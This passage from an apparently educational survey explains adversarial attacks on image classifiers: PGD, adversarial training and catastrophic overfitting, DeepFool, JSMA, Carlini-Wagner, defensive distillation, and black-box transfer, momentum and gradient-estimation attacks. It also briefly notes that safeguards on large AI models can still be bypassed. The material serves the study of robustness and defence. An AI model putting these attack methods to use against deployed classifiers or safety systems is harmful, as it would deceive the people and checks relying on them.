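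Mądry and colleagues used the same signed steps, but began at a random point within the budget and repeated the attack from several such points. This is projected gradient descent (PGD). Projection, which Biggio's group had also used, means replacing a point outside the permitted region with the nearest point inside it. (The attack climbs the loss, so "descent" refers to the negative of the loss.) In pseudocode, with R restarts and T steps:

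```
repeat R times:
    δ ← random values between −ε and ε
    δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x
    repeat T times:
        g ← gradient of loss(x + δ, y) with respect to δ
        δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
        δ ← clip(δ, −ε, ε)
        δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x
    if the network misclassifies x + δ: return x + δ
return "none found"
```

In the inner loop, the first clip enforces the budget and the second enforces the pixel range. The second clip cannot push δ over the budget, because x is a valid image and clipping only moves pixels back towards it. For an L2 budget, the attacker drops the sign function and replaces the first clip with a rule that shrinks δ to length ε whenever it is longer. Starting from δ = 0 with one restart gives BIM, and also setting T = 1 and α = ε gives FGSM.

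Random starts can solve the single-pixel problem described earlier, in which an attack with a budget of 0.20 fails because it starts at 0.50 and always brightens the pixel. A random start falls between 0.30 and 0.70, and from any start below 0.48 the attack darkens the pixel to an adversarial value, so each run succeeds 45% of the time. The chance that five runs all fail is only 5%.

### Choosing the steps and the loss

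The total distance covered by the steps, Tα, should ideally be at least 2ε, because a pixel that starts at one edge of its permitted range may need to reach the other. The CIFAR-10 attack that Mądry and colleagues used in training took 7 steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255, so it could cover 14/255 of the 16/255 needed. Their MNIST attack took 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3, so it could cover only two-thirds of the range. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tested networks with FGSM and with PGD of 20 and 100 steps. Its step size was ε/10, so 20 steps cover exactly 2ε.

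Steps that are too large can jump over a narrow peak in the loss, while very small ones waste computation. The sign function makes the step size α easier to choose because every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly α, whatever the scale of the gradient. Each step needs a new gradient, so 20 restarts of 100 steps require up to 2,000 times as much computation as FGSM.

The usual loss is cross-entropy, whose gradient shrinks towards zero as the network becomes more confident in the correct class. The sign function removes the effect of scale, but it cannot recover a direction once the gradient rounds to zero. Using the negative margin as the loss avoids this problem, because the logits do not flatten out in the same way. The choice of loss made little difference on the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist PGD. Its accuracy was 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD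 with cross-entropy, and 46.8% against 30 steps with Carlini and Wagner's loss, which is based on logit differences.

### Training as a min-max problem

An attack that needs little computation makes it practical to generate new adversarial examples throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on ordinary images and the loss on FGSM images made against the current network. This reduced their MNIST network's error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% to 90%.

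Mądry and colleagues expressed adversarial training as a single problem:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of max loss(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum is over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

and θ is the network's weights. The inner maximisation is the attacker's fixed-budget problem, and the outer minimisation is the trainer's problem. If the worst-case loss is close to zero for an image, no permitted perturbation can fool the network on it. This guarantee depends on the true maximum, however, and PGD supplies only a lower bound on it.

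For each batch of images, the training algorithm runs PGD on the current network, then takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed images, holding the perturbations fixed. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth losses: if δ* is the unique worst perturbation, the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights is the ordinary gradient at x + δ*, with δ* held fixed. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because ReLUs have kinks and PGD may stop at a local maximum, but in practice the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

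On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, the resulting network classified 98.8% of unperturbed test images correctly. Its accuracy was 95.6% against FGSM, 93.2% against one run of 40-step PGD, and 89.3% against 100-step PGD with 20 restarts. Each of these figures is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the last is the tightest.

MNIST is an unusually easy case. When Mądry and colleagues inspected the network, they found that its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, which applied thresholds to pixel brightness. A perturbation of 0.3 cannot move a black pixel above 0.5 or a white pixel below it, so a threshold at 0.5 removes the perturbation. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues point out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) that rounding pixels to black or white gives similar robustness without adversarial training. This shortcut is not available for natural photographs, which need the brightness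 levels in between.

CIFAR-10 was a harder test. The table gives the accuracy Mądry and colleagues measured for one architecture after three kinds of training, with ε = 8/255.

| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM images | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| On PGD images | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

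PGD training raised accuracy under the strongest of these attacks from 3.5% to 45.8%, but lowered accuracy on unperturbed images by about eight percentage points. It also required a large network. Small networks that could learn the ordinary task predicted the same class for every image after PGD training. These were leading results in 2017, but researchers have since improved on them considerably.

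### Is PGD a universal first-order attack?

Mądry and colleagues suggested that PGD is "universal" among first-order attacks, which use only the gradient of the loss. They conjectured that no such attack would find much higher losses than PGD, so a network that resists PGD should resist all of them. They compared this to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computation can break it.

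Their main evidence came from restarting PGD at 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. For each image and network, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The end points were about as far apart as random points within the budget, so the runs had not all converged on the same peak. Networks trained against PGD also resisted the other attacks tested, including attacks that used a different loss and adversarial images made for other networks.

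We can learn little from this evidence about peaks that are hard to reach from a random start. Suppose the attack reaches a much higher peak only if 20 particular pixels all start in the correct half of their range. About one start in a million meets this condition, so 100,000 random starts would have a 91% chance of all missing the peak. With 50 such pixels, the chance of finding it would be negligible. Mądry and colleagues argue only that first-order methods would struggle to find such peaks. Tjeng and colleagues later used an exact solver to find adversarial examples that PGD had missed.

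Tight clustering can also occur when the attack is failing. If the loss is almost flat around an image, as it was for the small neural networks that Biggio and colleagues attacked in 2013, every run stops near its starting point with a similar low loss, even though a different objective might lead to an adversarial example. The experiments therefore support PGD as a strong test for the kinds of network that Mądry and colleagues studied, but they don't establish that it works equally well against every defence. Researchers now usually add AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

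### Why training on FGSM fails

In the table, the network trained on FGSM images has 95.1% accuracy against FGSM and 0.0% against PGD. It also classifies FGSM images more accurately than unperturbed ones. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports the same effect on ImageNet and calls it label leaking. A network trained on FGSM images there scored 76.6% on clean images and 86% to 89% on FGSM images. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, so the perturbation contains a pattern that can reveal the label, and the network learns to recognise that pattern.

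Tramèr and colleagues identified the more general problem that a network can lower its training loss on FGSM images either by becoming robust or by changing its loss surface so that the gradient at the original image points in a direction that doesn't help the attack. In the single-pixel example, FGSM with a budget of 0.20 produces only the value 0.70, so training on its output does nothing to correct the error at 0.30.

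They found evidence of this in an Inception v3 network trained with a one-step attack. The one-step attack reached only 7% of the loss that a multi-step attack found on this network, compared with 19% on an ordinary Inception v3. The trained network's gradient was larger on average than the ordinary network's, but it was misleading because the loss curved sharply close to each image.

An attacker can escape this curved region by taking a small random step before computing the gradient. With a total budget of 16/256, this increased the trained network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps without the random step gave 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than a gradient step. PGD avoids the same problem by starting at a random point and recomputing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues also tried training on images made for other, fixed networks, since the network in training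 cannot weaken those attacks. This improved resistance to transferred images, but not to white-box attacks like the random-step one.

### Faster training and catastrophic overfitting

Running seven or ten PGD steps on every batch makes training several times slower, so researchers kept trying to make one-step training work. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that adding a random start often made it work. They tested each network on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, using 50-step PGD with 10 restarts. FGSM training from the original image gave 0.00% accuracy. With a random start and a step of 10/255, it gave 46.06% after 12 minutes of training. Seven-step PGD training with the same speed-ups reached 50.69%, but took 69 minutes.

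The method is fragile, and robust accuracy fell back to 0.00% with a step of 16/255. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting, in which the network still resists the one-step attack but no longer resists PGD. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) shows that a random start does not prevent it when larger perturbations are allowed, and argues that the start helps mainly by making the average perturbation shorter, which makes the linear approximation more accurate.

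Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined the collapse by saving the weights every 100 batches. Between two saved copies, accuracy against 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from a running average, which was still robust, to those of the collapsed network. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its original level, but about three-quarters of the robustness disappeared. Because the loss barely changes, training does not reverse the collapse. Pan's remedy is to monitor PGD accuracy on separate images and reset the weights to their running average when that accuracy drops. Combined with a modified training loss, this reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the highest result Pan knew of for a fast method.

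### Adversarial training in 2025 and 2026

Pan still calls adversarial training the most reliable known defence, and larger networks and training sets have made it much more effective than it was in 2017. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reviewed 186 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack. The most robust CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255 had an accuracy of 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on unperturbed images, where ordinary networks reach 99.5%. The CIFAR-10 networks trained for this budget were on average 7.6 points less accurate on unperturbed images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the average gap was 17.5 points.

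When a network trains for too long, its accuracy on attacked test images can peak and then fall, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls robust overfitting. One remedy it tests is to give the attacker and the trainer different objectives instead of the same loss.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how much extra computation could improve existing methods. Their best network trained on 300 million synthetic images and reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack. They predicted that accuracy would level off near 90%, and that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. In a small study, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly a tenth no longer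 fitted their original labels. The standard budget of 8/255 is therefore sometimes large enough to change what a person sees, so 100% is not a sensible target.

Developers also use adversarial training on large AI models, where the attacks are inputs designed to produce harmful answers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes it as the principal technique for making models resist deliberate misuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls it "a standard but flawed defense". Developers have made their safeguards much harder to bypass, but human experts and attack algorithms can still bypass them consistently.

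## Attacks that seek the smallest perturbation (DeepFool, JSMA and Carlini-Wagner)

PGD looks for an adversarial example within a fixed perturbation budget. Another family of attacks looks for the closest adversarial example it can find and returns its distance from the original input, so one run gives a result for every budget. This distance is only an upper bound on the minimum distortion. Most work on these attacks has tried to tighten the bound or reach it with less computation.

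### DeepFool

The L-BFGS attack belongs to this family, but it has to solve a series of optimisation problems for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues replaced them with repeated use of the distance formula for linear classifiers. For two classes and a score f, DeepFool treats the classifier as linear around the current image xᵢ and takes the shortest step to the boundary of that linear model:

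xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂²,

where ∇f is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. It then recomputes the gradient and repeats until the label changes. Because the steps often end exactly on the boundary, DeepFool enlarges the total perturbation by 2% to cross it.

With more than two classes, DeepFool again replaces the weight vectors in the multi-class formula with gradients and steps to the nearest linearised boundary. An L∞ version uses the L∞ formula to compute its steps.

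Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps to fool a network. On one CIFAR-10 network, the L2 norm of its perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's norm, compared with 2.4% for L-BFGS and 12% for FGSM. DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image, L-BFGS more than 50 and FGSM 0.18. The comparison is slightly unfair to FGSM because it had to use the same ε for all images, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of them.

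DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, as its designers acknowledge. In the earlier single-pixel example, it steps to the boundary at 0.74 and misses the closer adversarial example at 0.40. It can also move in the right direction but overshoot the boundary. If the margin at pixel value v is 0.5 − v² and the pixel starts at 0.4, the linear model places the boundary at 0.825, but the true boundary is at 0.707. The label has already changed at 0.825, so DeepFool stops there and reports a distance of about 0.43 instead of 0.31.

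Even so, DeepFool was accurate enough to correct some misleading measurements. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues continued training a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM images and tracked its robustness with both FGSM and DeepFool. The FGSM measurements overstated the improvement and missed an initial loss of robustness that DeepFool detected.

### Changing only a few pixels

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues tried to change as few pixels as possible, which means minimizing the perturbation's L0 norm. Their Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) uses the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every pixel. For a target class t, let α be the rate at which the output for t rises as a pixel brightens, and β the combined rate for all other classes. Brightening the pixel helps if α is positive and β is negative,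 and the attack gives such a pixel the score −αβ. The saliency map is the list of these scores.

Few single pixels meet both conditions, so in practice JSMA scores pairs of pixels. Suppose one pixel has α = 5 and β = 0.1, and another has α = −0.5 and β = −6. Each fails one condition, but together they have α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, which gives a score of 26.55. The attack sets the highest-scoring pair to full brightness, recomputes the Jacobian and continues until the network outputs the target class or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit.

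Papernot and colleagues ran 270,000 targeted attacks on an MNIST network, each allowed to change at most 14.5% of the pixels. The attacks succeeded 97.1% of the time, and the successful ones changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them worked 64.7% of the time. In an online study, people correctly read 95.3% of unaltered digits and 90% of digits in which the attack had changed up to about 14% of the pixels.

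JSMA never restores a pixel it has changed, so a bad early choice still counts towards the final number of changed pixels. The search over pairs also becomes impractical for large images. A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, which form about 36 billion pairs to score at every step.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the penalty form of the L-BFGS attack and tested alternatives for most of its parts. Their L2 attack solves

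minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ).

Here Zᵢ is the logit of class i, t is the target class, and κ is zero unless the attacker wants the network to make the error with high confidence. With κ = 0, f is positive while some other class has a larger logit than the target, and zero once the target's logit is the largest.

| Part of the attack | L-BFGS attack | Carlini-Wagner L2 attack |
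|---|---|---|
| Term for the wrong label | Cross-entropy | Difference of logits, with a floor |
| Constant c | Multiplies the distance; the largest that works is best | Multiplies the label term; the smallest that works is usually best |
| Pixel range | Limits built into the optimiser | Change of variables with tanh |
| Optimiser | L-BFGS | Adam, a form of gradient descent with momentum and adaptive step sizes |
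| Control over confidence | None | κ |

**The logit-difference loss.** In the L-BFGS example, brightening the dark pixel by t lowers the margin from 1 to 1 − 5t, so the boundary is at t = 0.2. With the logit-difference loss, the objective is t² + c·max(1 − 5t, 0). For any c of at least 0.08, its minimum is exactly at 0.2, because the loss term stops falling at the boundary and further brightening only adds distance. With cross-entropy instead, the minimum is at 0.2 only when c = 0.16. When c = 1, it moves to about 0.49, because cross-entropy keeps falling as confidence in the new label grows.

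Carlini and Wagner compared seven loss functions on MNIST. Cross-entropy always succeeded when they used tanh to keep pixels in range, but its perturbations were 25% to 29% larger than those found with the logit difference. Three losses based on probabilities succeeded on only 44% to 55% of randomly chosen targets.

They trace the difference to how the target's probability changes on a straight line from an image to its adversarial example. The target's logit rises almost linearly, so its probability stays near zero for much of the distance and then climbs steeply. They measured a gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the adversarial example. The attack cannot start without a huge c, but as the gradient grows, a c that large makes the distance term negligible.

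This explanation fits losses that use the probability directly. It is less convincing for targeted cross-entropy, −ln pₜ, which is close to the logit gap when pₜ is small and so has a useful gradient at the start. A better explanation for that loss seems to be that it keeps rewarding extra confidence after the input has crossed the boundary.

**Keeping pixels in range.** Clipping pixels after each step interferes with optimisers that use momentum, because the next step assumes a position that the clipping has changed. Putting the clipping inside the loss function creates flat regions, where a pixel that has gone out of range has no gradient to bring it back. Carlini and Wagner instead write each pixel as

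xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

and optimise over w. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every w gives a valid image: 0 gives a pixel value of 0.5, and 2 gives 0.98. This mattered less than the choice of loss. With the best loss and random targets, ordinary clipping after each step gave perturbations about 2% smaller than tanh did, while clipping inside the loss made them 18% larger.

**Choosing c.** On a real network, a large c sends the first steps of gradient descent straight towards the wrong class, and the descent may then settle far from the nearest adversarial example, unlike in the toy example, where any sufficiently large c will do. On MNIST, values below 0.1 rarely worked, while values above 1 always worked but gave larger perturbations. Carlini and Wagner use a binary search for the smallest c that succeeds. The resulting distance was within 5% of the distance for the best c in 70% of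 cases, and within 30% in 98%. The search is slow because each value of c needs a new optimisation, which took up to 10,000 steps in their tests.

The attack can also start from several random points, none further from the original than the closest adversarial example found so far, to reduce the risk of stopping at a poor local minimum. Finally, it rounds the pixels to whole brightness steps. The perturbations are so small that rounding can undo the misclassification. If that happens, the attack restores it with a search that changes one pixel value at a time.

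The attack continues until the target's logit leads every other logit by κ, the confidence parameter. Raising κ makes the perturbation larger, but it also transfers better to other networks. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks, each on half of the data, and attacked one with images made for the other. The success rate rose steadily with κ and was close to 100% at κ = 20.

### The L0 and L∞ versions

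Gradient descent cannot minimise L0 directly, because the number of changed pixels has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner therefore run their L2 attack repeatedly on a shrinking set of pixels. After each success, they multiply each pixel's change by the gradient of f at that pixel to estimate how much the change contributed to the misclassification. They restore the pixel with the smallest estimated contribution to its original value, exclude it from further changes and run the attack again from the previous solution. When the L2 attack fails, they keep the last successful image. JSMA instead starts with no changed pixels and adds more. Both searches are greedy, so neither guarantees the smallest possible set of changed pixels.

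The gradient of the L∞ norm is nonzero only for the pixel with the largest change. If two pixels have changed by almost the same amount, reducing one lets the other grow, and the attack can alternate between them without making progress. Carlini and Wagner replace the norm with Σ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0), which penalises every change larger than τ. They start with τ = 1, lower it by 10% whenever all the changes are below τ, and stop when any change is not.

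### Distances compared with earlier attacks

Carlini and Wagner attacked 1,000 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table gives the mean distortion for the easiest target class and for a random one. The JSMA figures come from the better of two versions on each data set, and JSMA counts each colour value as a separate pixel.

| Norm and attack | MNIST, easiest | MNIST, random | CIFAR-10, easiest | CIFAR-10, random |
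|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, Carlini-Wagner | 8.5 | 16 | 5.9 | 13 |
| L0, JSMA | 17 | 45 | 20 | 58 |
| L2, Carlini-Wagner | 1.36 | 1.76 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| L2, DeepFool (untargeted) | 2.11 | – | 0.85 | – |
| L∞, Carlini-Wagner | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.0092 | 0.013 |
| L∞, BIM | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.0078 | 0.014 |

The improvement was large under L0 and L2 but small under L∞, where BIM did slightly better on the easiest CIFAR-10 targets. The new attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 and L∞ attacks, but only 10 times slower than BIM. On ImageNet, the mean L∞ distortion for an untargeted attack was 0.004, or about one brightness step.

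A stronger attack can also change what researchers infer about a network. When Papernot and colleagues ran JSMA on an all-black image, the results for targets 0, 2, 3 and 5 looked like those digits, suggesting that the network needed the same features as a person. Carlini and Wagner's attacks found smaller changes to the black image, and none of the results was recognisable as a digit.

The average distance reported for DeepFool depends heavily on who ran the attack, because an attack's results depend on the code and settings as well as the algorithm. Carlini and Wagner reported a mean L2 distortion on ImageNet of 0.91 for DeepFool and 0.32 for their own attack. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, used different implementations and found the reverse, with 0.38 for DeepFool and 0.47 for Carlini-Wagner,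 although their DeepFool failed on 1.5% of the ImageNet images and a quarter of the MNIST images.

### How defensive distillation stopped the earlier attacks

Distillation means training one network, usually a small one, on the probabilities that another network outputs. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned it into a defence by giving both networks the same architecture and adding a temperature T to the softmax:

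pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

A high temperature makes the probabilities more equal. The defence has four steps:

1. Train the first network at a high temperature.
2. Record its probabilities for every training image at the same temperature.
3. Train the second network on these probabilities, again at that temperature.
4. Use the second network to classify new images, with T = 1.

At temperature T = 100, JSMA's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. At every temperature tested, accuracy on ordinary images dropped by less than 1.4 percentage points.

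Papernot and colleagues argued that a high temperature makes the network less sensitive to its input. Dividing by T does reduce the derivatives of the probabilities when the logits are fixed, but during training the logits grow to compensate. In the earlier example, logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 give the cat class a probability of 0.66 at T = 1 but 0.34 at T = 100. To output 0.66 at T = 100, the network has to learn logits of 200, 100 and 10. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in one distilled at T = 100.

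When T returns to 1, the softmax no longer divides these large logits by T = 100. The probability of "dog" becomes about e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and the probability of "cat" rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanishes. Papernot and colleagues had measured this effect and took it as a sign of robustness. On CIFAR-10, distillation at T = 100 raised the number of test images with a mean gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰ from eight to 7,908 out of 10,000.

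L-BFGS, DeepFool and the version of JSMA that uses probabilities failed because they had no gradient to follow. Papernot and colleagues had chosen that version of JSMA for their test. L-BFGS worked again when Carlini and Wagner gave it a logit-based loss. The logit version of JSMA failed because it gives equal weight to changes in every logit. It rejects a pixel that adds 10 to the target's logit if the pixel also adds 15 to the logit of a class that the network has no chance of predicting. Distillation enlarges such irrelevant changes. FGSM still failed when the logits were divided by T, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

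Their own attacks use logits and compare the target class's logit only with the largest of the others. They succeeded on every image under all three norms. For random targets, distillation raised the mean L2 distortion from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 increase is about 80%, but a distortion of 0.60 is still a root-mean-square change of less than three brightness steps per colour value. On MNIST, temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the distance to the adversarial examples that the L2 attack found, even though JSMA's success rate fell sharply as temperature rose. Distillation had therefore hidden the gradient without moving the decision boundary far.

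Carlini and Wagner also defeated the defence without using its gradients. Images made for an ordinary network with κ = 40 fooled the distilled network every time. Papernot's group later revised the defence to deal with its numerical problems, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018). The survey also notes that distillation can count as gradient masking, a term for defences that hide useful gradients.

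### Successors

**EAD.** Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, added an L1 penalty to the Carlini-Wagner objective:

minimise c·f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂².

Setting β = 0 recovers the original attack. EAD also needed a different optimiser, because with the tanh substitution, raising β from 0 to 0.01 on MNIST lowered the mean L1 distortion only from 22.5 to 22.3. EAD takes an ordinary gradient step and then shrinks every pixel's change by β, restoring any pixel that has changed by β or less to its original value. With this method, the same increase in β lowered the L1 distortion from 22.6 to 13.6.

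On ImageNet, a version of EAD that selects for low L1 distortion reduced that distortion from 232 to 41 but raised the L2 distortion from 0.71 to 1.60. EAD also defeated defensive distillation, and its images transferred better than Carlini-Wagner's. At best, nearly 99% of the EAD images made for an ordinary MNIST network fooled a distilled one, compared with 88% for Carlini-Wagner in the same tests.

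**Decoupled direction and norm (DDN).** Rony and colleagues removed the search over c. They found that the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across MNIST images, so no single value works well for all of them. DDN instead keeps a current distance ε. At each iteration it takes a step along the cross-entropy gradient, scaled to a fixed length. It then lowers ε by 5% if the previous image was adversarial, or raises it by 5% if it was not, and rescales the whole perturbation to length ε. Near the boundary, one increase and one decrease multiply ε by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the distance still falls slowly.

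On MNIST, DDN reached a mean L2 distortion of 1.46 with 100 gradient computations, while Carlini-Wagner reached 1.40 with about 54,000. On ImageNet, DDN found closer examples than Carlini-Wagner (0.38 compared with 0.47) and took about 10 minutes for 1,000 images instead of 35 hours. DDN was therefore fast enough to use in adversarial training. At an L2 budget of 1.5 on MNIST, a network trained with DDN kept 87.2% accuracy under the strongest of three attacks on each image. The network from Mądry and colleagues, which was trained against L∞ attacks, kept 67.3%.

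The same tests show that a single attack's bound can be loose. On the Mądry MNIST network, the mean L2 distortion was 4.96 for DeepFool, 2.08 for Carlini-Wagner and 1.84 for DDN. Taking the smallest distortion found for each image lowered the mean to 1.69, so for some images another attack found a closer adversarial example than DDN did.

Other attacks search mainly near the decision boundary. The attack in *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) reaches the boundary quickly, then reduces the distortion while moving along it. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB; Croce and Hein, 2019), designed for L1, L2 and L∞, uses linearised boundaries as DeepFool does. Unlike DeepFool, it pulls each step towards the original image and moves part of the way back whenever it crosses the boundary, so it can keep reducing the perturbation after finding its first adversarial example.

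Brendel, Bethge and colleagues also published a boundary-following attack in 2019. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies, which may be far from the original, and finds a boundary point between the two. Each step solves a small optimisation problem to find the point closest to the original that lies on the linearised boundary, within the pixel range and within a short distance of the current point. The attack works under L0, L1, L2 and L∞. Because it begins at the boundary, it can avoid the flat region around the original image where attacks such as L-BFGS stall. However, it still needs a usable gradient at the boundary and can end at a local minimum.

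## Attacks without access to the network's gradients

Nearly all the attacks on deep networks described so far are white-box attacks. A black-box attacker can build adversarial examples on a different network and hope that they transfer to the target, search using the probabilities that the target returns, or search using only the predicted label.

### Training a substitute on the target's own labels

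In the experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, adversarial examples sometimes fooled a second network, but the attacker had plenty of labelled training data. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assumed an attacker who has only a handful of images but can ask the target to label any image. The attacker trains a substitute network in rounds:

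1. Collect a small starting set, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Ask the target to label every new image in the set.
3. Train the substitute on the labelled images.
4. For each image x, add a new image x + λ·sign(J), where J is the gradient of the substitute's output for the label that the target gave x, and λ is 0.1.
5. Return to step 2.

Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. The new images lie in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, which helps the substitute learn the target's decision boundaries. Choosing the new images with Gaussian noise did not work. Once the substitute is trained, the attacker runs an ordinary white-box attack such as FGSM on it.

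Papernot and colleagues uploaded MNIST to MetaMind, an online service that trained a network on it and returned only labels. The network's accuracy was 94.97%. A substitute network that started from 150 test images reached only 81% accuracy, yet MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the FGSM images made with it at ε = 0.3. When the substitute started from 100 digits the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the misclassification rate was 78.72%. In a separate test with ε = 0.4, the transfer rate ranged from 43% to 76% across nine substitute architectures, so the choice of architecture mattered more than the researchers suggest when they call its effect limited.

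They repeated the attack on classifiers that Amazon and Google had trained. With 800 queries and a logistic regression substitute, the error rates were 96.19% for Amazon's classifier and 88.94% for Google's. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports the same two results and shows that adversarial examples also transfer between different kinds of classifier, including decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods.

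These were easy targets. All three services trained their models on digits that the researchers supplied, Amazon's classifier turned out to be linear, and a perturbation of 0.3 is plainly visible. The experiments showed that an attacker needs neither the weights nor the training data, but the researchers did not attack a commercial product trained on its owner's data.

### Momentum and ensembles

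An attacker who already has networks trained for the same task can skip the queries altogether. The difficulty is that a stronger attack on the substitute may transfer less well. BIM fools the substitute more often than FGSM does, but its perturbations depend more on that network's peculiarities. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, addressed this with MI-FGSM, which adds a running total of past gradients to BIM:

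mₜ₊₁ = μmₜ + gₜ / ‖gₜ‖₁, and xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α·sign(mₜ₊₁),

where gₜ is the input gradient at xₜ, m₀ is zero and μ sets how much of the past to keep. The best value was about 1, which keeps all of it.

Suppose one pixel's normalised gradient alternates between +3 and −2 in some small unit. Over four steps, BIM moves the pixel up, down, up and down, back to where it began. With μ = 1 the running total is 3, 1, 4 and 2, so MI-FGSM moves the pixel up every time. Directions that persist across steps are more likely to reflect something other networks share.

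The table shows how often 1,000 ImageNet images, altered to fool Inception v3 with ε = 16/255, fooled each of four networks. The last network was trained on other networks' adversarial examples, as Tramèr and colleagues proposed.

| Attack | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% | 4.8% |
| BIM | 100% | 22.8% | 16.2% | 4.1% |
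| MI-FGSM | 100% | 48.8% | 35.6% | 7.8% |

More iterations made BIM's images transfer less often, while MI-FGSM's success rate stayed high. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) cites this as evidence that momentum stabilises the updates.

Attacking several networks at once helped even more. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of three ordinary networks, ran MI-FGSM on the average and tested the resulting images on a fourth. The images fooled the fourth network 70% to 88% of the time, depending on which network was held out. With six networks in the ensemble, the attack fooled held-out adversarially trained networks 23% to 40% of the time, although their training was meant to stop transferred attacks. Dong and colleagues compare attacking more networks to training a model on more data, which helps it do better on new cases. Their method won both attack contests at NIPS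 2017.

Targeted attacks transfer much less often. Even with a budget three times as large, 48/255, and an ensemble of six networks, an ordinary held-out network gave the chosen label only 11% to 18% of the time, and an adversarially trained one less than 1%. The same images fooled the ensemble over 99% of the time. An untargeted example succeeds on the second network if it leaves the region of the correct class in any direction, but a targeted one must also land in the region of one particular class out of 1,000. Networks that have the same boundary around the correct class may have different classes beyond it.

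Momentum is still standard in transfer attacks. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) discusses MI-FGSM and a later variant with Nesterov momentum, which computes the gradient slightly ahead of the current point.

### Estimating the gradient from probabilities

If the target returns probabilities, the attacker can measure slopes directly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, change one pixel value slightly in both directions and compare the results:

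gᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h,

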